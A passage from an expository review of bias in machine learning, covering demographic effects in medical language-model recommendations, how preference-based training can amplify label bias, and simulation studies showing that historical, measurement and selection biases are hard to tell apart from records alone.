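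The income result could be historical bias, because an accurate account of American medicine would show richer patients getting more scans. The study can't confirm this, since it examined the models' answers and not their training data.

### Results from 2026

Tests of models released in 2026 have found smaller effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays, varying the patient's race and sex in the accompanying text. All three models changed some recommendations, but the average shifts were less than 6% of one step on the rating scales. For example, GPT-5.4's recommended treatment averaged 0.052 points more invasive for Hispanic patients on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving about one patient in 20 up a step.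 The choice of model mattered far more, because the three models' diagnoses agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The researchers did not check which recommendations were correct.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of the service with 60 cases, each in 16 versions. Race and gender had no significant effect on how urgently it told patients to seek care, but Medical Brief reports that the margins of error did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a more obvious problem, which is that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

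Other studies published in 2026 mostly tested older models, with conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on pain cases. The cases gave the patient's race and sex either directly or through a name, in case a direct label made the models more careful. None of 1,386 comparisons in the main panel showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were too small to matter much, but a smaller test of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

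*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 1,152 descriptions of patients with eating problems. When the symptoms clearly fitted anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed it, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients with the same symptoms.

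The models may rely on stereotypes mainly when the clinical facts leave the diagnosis uncertain, which would explain why the clear cases showed no gap. McCalla and colleagues required a single diagnosis with no explanation, so a slight preference for depression could determine the answer. The ambiguous cases had no correct diagnosis, so the study can't show which patients the models misdiagnosed. The results don't fully match the stereotype of anorexia as a disease of White girls, since the models diagnosed it more often in men than in women, and most often in Asian patients.

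Some apparent bias may be random variation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) found that adding a patient's race and sex to exam questions changed 20.3% of six models' answers. But models can also change their answers when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their clinical decisions when researchers repeated the same prompt. The models and tasks differed, but the range shows why 20.3% means little without knowing how often the answers change when the same question is repeated. The added text also gave many patients an age of 45, even in a question about a newborn.

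Chance could also explain the few differences reported in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026). GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy on text-only cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed three and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed one. Chance alone would make about five of the 108 comparisons significant at the usual 5% threshold.

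### From training data to answers

These tests show that words about a patient can change a model's answer, but not which text or stage of training caused the change.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended pain treatment differently across groups defined by race and gender, which is the best evidence that pre-training can cause racial differences. Their developers had not yet trained them on human ratings, so Young and Matthews conclude that models can learn the disparity from text. The models could still have learned it from news or fiction instead of old medical writing.

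The evidence for representation bias is less direct. GPT-4's invented cases generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, which could mean that medical texts seldom mention them. Zack and colleagues also cite a model trained on clinical notes that predicted hospital readmission less accurately for Black patients. This could be because the model had fewer notes about Black patients or because those notes were less complete. To separate these explanations, researchers could train models on different amounts of text of the same quality about the same group. Languages with few medical texts pose a similar problem, although a model can transfer some knowledge from other languages, as skin-image classifiers do between skin tones.

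Human ratings bring back an explicit label, and with it a clear route for label bias. Raters' preferences stand in for medical correctness, but raters may prefer an answer because it sounds confident or matches what they learned years ago. A common method gives each answer a score *r* so that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

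If 60% of raters prefer A, the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then favours high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. Fully optimised training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With a *β* of 0.1, a model that gave both answers equally often before this training would give A about 98% of the time.

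Pre-training would reproduce a 60–40 split in the text, but training on ratings can turn a 60–40 preference into a near certainty. This makes the error much worse if raters favor the outdated formula and almost removes it if they favor the current one, which may be what happened with the myth about brain size. Collecting more ratings from similar people would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% preference. Zack and colleagues warn that human feedback can introduce biases, but they did not test this.

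### Counting bias in text

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tried to find and reduce bias in the text itself. They list 16 types of bias in text data, none of them called historical bias, and note that the types often overlap. They consider label bias less important when a model learns from unlabelled text, which applies to pre-training but not to training on human ratings.

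To measure representation bias, they count the words that refer to each group and compare each group's share with an equal split:

*DR* = ½ Σ |share of group *i* − 1/*M*|,

where *M* is the number of groups. A score of 0 means that the text mentions every group equally often. This is a different idea from Suresh and Guttag's, which concerns how well a model works for the people who use it. A text could mention men and women equally often and still describe only men's symptoms of a heart attack.

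Reducing one type of bias can make another worse. Suppose a text has 80 sentences about White patients and 20 about Black patients, and five of the 20 repeat a false claim about lung capacity. The *DR* score is 0.30. Deleting the five false sentences removes a source of historical bias, but it also lowers the share of sentences about Black patients from 20% to about 16% and raises the score to 0.34.

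Developers can also add copies of sentences with the groups swapped. This balances the counts, but copying a false claim about Black patients' lungs would add a false claim about White patients' lungs. A swap can also make a true medical sentence false, for example by giving a woman prostate cancer. Görge and colleagues therefore filter out strong stereotypes first and offer a version of the method that checks whether each swapped sentence still makes sense.

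The researchers then fine-tuned several small language models on the edited text. The models did not consistently do better on standard tests of bias, even though the text had become less biased by the researchers' measures. Fine-tuning adds relatively little training to a model that has already learned from unedited text, and the result shows that cleaner data at this late stage may not undo what the model learned earlier. The experiment didn't test what would happen if developers edited all the text before pre-training.

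### Which biases researchers discuss

The types of bias are easier to apply when developers adapt a language model to a specific medical task, because they choose a set of people and a label. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 on models used to look for signs of mental illness in text, and counted how many mentioned each kind of problem.

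| Problem | Papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Representation bias | 52 (26%) |
| Doubts about the proxy for illness | 38 (19%) |
| Bias among the people who labelled the text | 8 (4%) |
| Pre-existing bias in the data | 3 (1.5%) |

These figures show what researchers chose to discuss, not how common each bias was. Representation bias may get the most attention because researchers can look for it by counting people, while to find pre-existing bias they must judge how the text came to be written. One of the three papers that mentioned pre-existing bias warned that whoever writes a medical note may introduce bias.

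Only 43 papers reported any demographic details, and 122 didn't report how many people their data covered. English was the language of 153 papers, but about half of them didn't state this explicitly.

The labels were often weak too. Only 17 papers specified that trained clinicians had provided them. One popular dataset labels Reddit users as depressed if they write that they have received a diagnosis, and puts other users in a comparison group, which can therefore include people with undiagnosed depression. If doctors miss depression more often in men than in women, this label will too, and adding more male Reddit users would not correct it. Developers would need to assess a sample of users from both the depressed and comparison groups with clinical interviews.

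## Why the records alone cannot show which bias is present

In most of the cases above, at least two types of bias could explain the same records. This problem is easier to study with simulated data because researchers choose how much of each bias to add and therefore know the right answer. In one such simulation, historical bias and measurement bias in a label produce the same records, so no analysis of those records can tell which bias is present.

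### Adding known amounts of bias

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a simulator that generates people with resources, such as salary or skill, and outcomes, such as repaying a loan. Each person belongs to group *A* = 0 or group *A* = 1. In simplified form, a person's true score is

*S* = *αR* − *β*_h*A* + noise,

where *R* is the person's resources, *α* is how much they matter, and *β*_h is the strength of historical bias against the second group. The score that reaches the records is

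*P* = *S* − *β*_m*A* + noise = *αR* − (*β*_h + *β*_m)*A* + noise,

where *β*_m is the strength of measurement bias. People whose recorded score is above a cutoff get a positive label. Only the sum *β*_h + *β*_m affects the records, so a gap of 4 points can arise in many ways.

| Historical bias | Measurement bias | Recorded gap | True gap | Correction to the second group's recorded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
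| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Add 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Add 4 |

The two noise terms also merge into one, and collecting more records would not divide the 4-point gap into its parts.

When the bias is in a feature, the label can help show which kind it is. Suppose the second group scores 4 points lower on a college admission test. If the test is accurate and injustice has held back the group's skills, students with the same score will do equally well at college regardless of group. If the test understates the group's skills, students in that group will do better at college than others with the same score. Similarly, if patients with dark skin collapse more often than other patients with the same pulse oximeter reading, the device may be overstating their oxygen levels.

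This comparison works only if the label, here the college marks, is accurate. If colleges also mark the second group down by the equivalent of 4 points, its students will appear to do no better than others with the same test score. The records will then look the same as if the test and marks were both fair and the groups really differed in skill.

### Skewed samples that resemble historical bias

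A skewed sample can look like the result of historical bias. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups have a disease, and half of each group's cases are severe. Everyone in the first group reaches the hospital, but 100 of the 200 people with mild disease in the second group do not. In the hospital's records, 50% of the first group's patients and 67% of the second group's have severe disease. The records could be identical if injustice had made the second group sicker and everyone had reached the hospital.

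If 100 mild cases are missing, a developer could correct the data by counting each recorded mild case in the second group twice. This correction would make the data wrong if no cases are missing. A survey of people outside the hospital could show whether any are.

Favier, Calders and colleagues prove in *How to be fair?* (2024) that selection of this kind can explain any gap between two groups' overall rates. Even if the true rates in the population were equal, some pattern of missing people could have produced the recorded rates, whatever they are.

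Selection can also make a correct model look unfair. In the example, a perfect model would label 67% of the second group's recorded patients as severe and 50% of the first group's. An auditor who required equal rates on these records would reject the model, even though it would give equal rates in the full population.

### Explanations that the records can rule out

We can still use the records to rule out some explanations. Favier and colleagues describe an invented dataset of men and women, each with a positive or negative label, which we can read as "suitable" or "unsuitable" for a job.

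| Degree | Men recorded as suitable | Women recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

One possible explanation is that men and women are equally likely to be suitable, and that labelling errors depend only on a person's sex and true suitability. The men's labels must then contain no errors, since random errors would not leave one degree at 0% and another at 100%, so the true rate for men is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have a positive label, so errors can mislabel at most a third of suitable women. The true rate for women is then at most 27% divided by two-thirds, or about 41%. This is well below 71%, so the explanation fails.

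A second explanation is that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable, but raters wrongly rejected a third of the suitable women. This would explain why the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's at every degree. But the same rates could also occur if women received worse training for the same degree and were suitable less often, which would be historical bias.

Another dataset invented by Favier and colleagues is consistent with equal overall rates, but the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. They conclude that choosing among the remaining possibilities requires prior information or assumptions. Their proofs also assume that errors and selection don't depend on other features, such as the degree. Real errors often depend on such features, so even more explanations are possible.

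### Simulated tests of remedies

For each test, Baumann and colleagues simulated 100,000 people, trained a model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. With no bias, the model was right 86% of the time and accepted 43% of each group. They then added one type of bias at a time and tried several remedies, including blinding, which removes group membership from the model's inputs.

| Simulated bias | Effect of blinding |
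|---|---|
| Historical bias in a feature | None |
| Measurement bias in a feature | Lower accuracy and new gaps between groups |
| Historical bias in the label | Equal acceptance rates |
| Measurement bias in the label | Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates |

Blinding had no effect in the first case because the feature already reflected the difference between the groups. In the second case, a model given each person's group could correct for the faulty feature with only a slight loss of accuracy, and blinding prevented this.

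The last two rows can come from identical records, and blinding then produces the same model for both. That model's predictions are right for both groups if the label was faulty, but too high for the second group and too low for the first if the label was accurate. A developer who sees equal acceptance rates therefore can't tell from the records whether blinding corrected an error or introduced one.

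Blinding worked on the label in these tests only because the simulated features, unlike chest X-rays, did not reveal a person's group.

Baumann and colleagues also tried setting separate cutoffs for the two groups. When the label was accurate, the cutoffs could equalise whichever measure the researchers chose, although other gaps often grew. When the label was mismeasured, cutoffs meant to equalise the share of qualified people whom the model accepted did so only among people recorded as qualified. Among people who really were qualified, the share still differed between the groups. A developer with only the recorded label would wrongly conclude that the model was fair and accurate.

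Equal acceptance rates can be checked without a label, and enforcing them removed the effect of the faulty label. But this depended on the simulator's linear equations, which lowered every score in the second group by the same amount. Suppose four women have true scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, four men have the same scores, and a bank should accept anyone above 6. If the records understate every woman's score by 3, they show 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the bank accepts no women. Lowering the women's cutoff until the bank accepts two women, the same number as men, selects the right two because the error didn't change their order.

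Now suppose the bank's clerks are strict with women on low salaries and lenient with women on high salaries. They subtract 4 points from the women with true scores of 7 and 3 and add 4 to those with 9 and 5, so true scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 are recorded as 13, 3, 9 and −1. The bank already accepts two women and two men, so a rule requiring equal acceptance rates changes nothing, but the bank has accepted the woman with a true score of 5 instead of the one with 7. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a thesis by Baumann, includes a simulation of this kind. In it, requiring equal acceptance rates barely affected the other gaps, while blinding still removed them.

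The thesis also tests representation bias. Randomly removing members of one group had no effect on accuracy or fairness until almost none were left. Removing them selectively, so that mainly people with few resources remained, produced large gaps. Random removal was harmless because the simulated groups followed the same rule, which the model could learn from either group. This result is a poor guide to skin images, since a cancer can look different on dark skin.

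*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent-based model, which simulates individual participants, to generate loan applications from two demographic groups with controlled amounts of bias. This added detail may make tests of remedies more realistic. But because the researcher still has to choose the biases, a simulator can show how a remedy performs under a given bias, not which bias a hospital's records contain.

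### Learning the bias and the classifier together

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for training a model on biased labels, provided that someone can describe the bias. The developer writes the description as a short program of logical rules with probabilities. For example, one rule might be that a bank wrongly rejects 10% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan.

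A neural network first predicts whether an applicant can repay. If it gives an applicant from a poor neighbourhood a 70% chance, the program turns this into a 63% chance of approval. Training compares the 63% with the recorded decision and adjusts the network. After training, the developer can remove the program and use the network's own prediction.

This works only if the 10% comes from a source other than the records. Suppose the records show that the bank approved 42% of one group of applicants. Perhaps 42% could repay and the bank wrongly rejected none of them, or 60% could repay and it rejected 30% of them, or 84% could repay and it rejected half. All three possibilities fit the records equally well, so training on them cannot determine which is correct. Adriaensen and colleagues note that learning the bias and the classifier together has no unique solution, and that some of the solutions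 may contain biased classifiers. They leave this setting out of their study.

They adapted Baumann and colleagues' equations for their simulations and merged historical and measurement bias in the label into a single parameter, because the two are mathematically equivalent there. A developer can still write a separate rule for each cause, but needs outside evidence to set the size of each.

Adriaensen and colleagues also tested their method on records of 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had asked people to guess which students passed, after priming them to be biased against male students. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these guesses, using the known results to estimate the bias. Their method predicted the real results better than the other bias-reduction methods they tried. But the other methods appeared better when judged against the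 biased guesses, so a developer without the exam results would probably have chosen the wrong method.

### More data under label bias

Collecting more records can also make a model less fair while making it appear fairer. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) studied how this happens when the labels are biased. They point out that data alone can't reveal label bias, because whether a label is biased depends on what the model is meant to predict.

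The researchers first used US census records that show whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. They supposed that income was a proxy for something else, such as the income a person's skills deserved. To simulate this, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until equal shares of women and men had positive labels.

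The researchers began with labelled records for ten people and added records for up to 200 more, using a method that chooses records expected to improve both accuracy and fairness. When they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the model was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated construct, and that gap widened with more data.

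The change from a tenth to a third affects about 23% of all women. A model that perfectly learned the recorded labels would be wrong about these women and nobody else. Its accuracy gap would be zero when measured against the records and 23 points when measured against the construct. Training on more records brings the model closer to this result. Part of the gap comes from the simulation, because the researchers chose the women at random and no model could have identified them from their features.

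The second test avoids this problem by using real disagreements between people. It used 1,471 Twitter posts, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten crowd workers. To create a worst case, the researchers kept the label from the most biased available worker for each post. They compared these labels with earlier ones from workers who had been told to consider context. As the training data grew, the accuracy gap between posts in African American English and other posts shrank when measured against the biased labels but widened when measured against the more careful ones.

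In both tests, the wrong group also appeared disadvantaged according to the recorded labels. Some methods automatically collect more data on whichever group the model serves worse. With the census records, such a method would have collected more data on men.

### Moral assumptions behind the names

Even a perfect measurement of the true gap between groups would not settle whether to call it historical bias. Baumann and colleagues explain this using two assumptions described by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. The first, "what you see is what you get", holds that the records reflect people's real characteristics and that differences between groups are a legitimate basis for different decisions. The opposite assumption, "we're all equal", holds that groups don't differ in the characteristics that matter, so any recorded gap must come from faulty observation.

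Corinna Hertweck and colleagues added the possibility that two groups have the same potential, but unfair treatment has prevented one group from realising it. The records can then be accurate even though the gap between the groups is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life bias", which is close to historical bias in the sense used here.

A recorded gap of 4 points therefore involves no bias under the first assumption and 4 points of measurement bias under the second. Under the third, it is 4 points of historical bias if the records are accurate. Hardly anyone would call the higher rate of Alzheimer's disease in older people historical bias, but many people would use the term for a disease that was more common in a neighbourhood because its housing was damp.

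These assumptions are partly factual, so evidence can contradict them. In the health-spending case, a developer who assumed that Black and White patients were equally ill would have underestimated Black patients' need for care, because Black patients had more chronic conditions. Researchers can also investigate whether damp housing caused a disease, but whether that cause was unjust and whether a model should reproduce its effects are moral questions.

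### Evidence from outside the records

The most direct way to separate measurement bias from a real difference between groups is to get trustworthy labels for a random subset of people. If the recorded gap is 4 points and the true gap in the subset is 1.5, measurement bias accounts for the other 2.5.

Adriaensen and colleagues calculate how large the subset must be. To estimate an error rate to within *ε* with confidence *γ*, a team needs about

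*n* = ln(2/(1 − *γ*)) / (2*ε*²)

people. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives 184. Halving the margin to 5 points raises it to about 738.

Estimating how often doctors miss heart attacks in women would require 184 women who really had heart attacks. If 10% of women with chest symptoms are having a heart attack, a hospital would need to give definitive tests to about 1,840 of these women. The formula is conservative, and the usual margin-of-error calculation would require only about half as many. The hospital would still have to select the women at random, because letting doctors choose whom to test would bring back the selective-labels problem.

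A team that can't collect such a subset may be able to use outside knowledge of how the records arose. In the invented hospital where heart attacks went untested, the recorded rates were 6% for women and 9% for men. Suppose a study elsewhere found that doctors miss 40% of heart attacks in women and 10% in men. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of cases that doctors find gives 6/0.6 = 10% for women and 9/0.9 = 10% for men. If the study's estimate for women were 30% instead of the correct 40%, the corrected rate would be 8.6%, still closer to the true 10% than the recorded 6% is.

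Simulations by Adriaensen and colleagues also suggest that small errors in the assumed amount of bias have little effect on accuracy. When the true probability of label bias was 30%, models were most accurate if trained with an assumed value of 30%, and almost as accurate with values close to it. But the simulated errors followed the program's rules, and real errors may follow a different pattern. If doctors mainly miss heart attacks with mild symptoms, a program that treats every heart attack as equally easy to miss could have the right overall rate and still correct the wrong patients' labels.

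When the amount of bias is unknown, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much difference it could make. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) developed a general tool for this in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The user describes how errors might enter the data and sets a limit, such as 5% of labels being wrong. The tool then calculates the lowest and highest values that a fairness measure could really have.

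Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 whom doctors recorded as ill, and a model misses ten of them. Its recorded false negative rate is 10%. If 5% of all labels are wrong, and every error is an ill patient whom doctors recorded as healthy, then 50 more patients are ill, for a total of 150. In the worst case, the model misses all 50, and its true false negative rate is 60/150 = 40%. In the best case, it flags all 50, and the rate is 10/150 = 7%. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the true rate is between 9% and 18%.

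Fawkes and colleagues applied their tool to 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and found that small amounts of bias could make many fairness results uninformative. On the census data, they examined a model trained to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, they could not rule out the largest possible gap in those rates. Comparisons of how many people a model selects in each group were more robust because they don't use the label.

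These are worst cases, and further assumptions can narrow the range. In the example, if doctors missed ill patients at random, the model would miss about five of the extra 50, and its true false negative rate would remain 10%. But doctors and the model may both overlook mild cases, which would make the true rate higher. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They advise researchers to start with as few assumptions as possible, then add others one at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.
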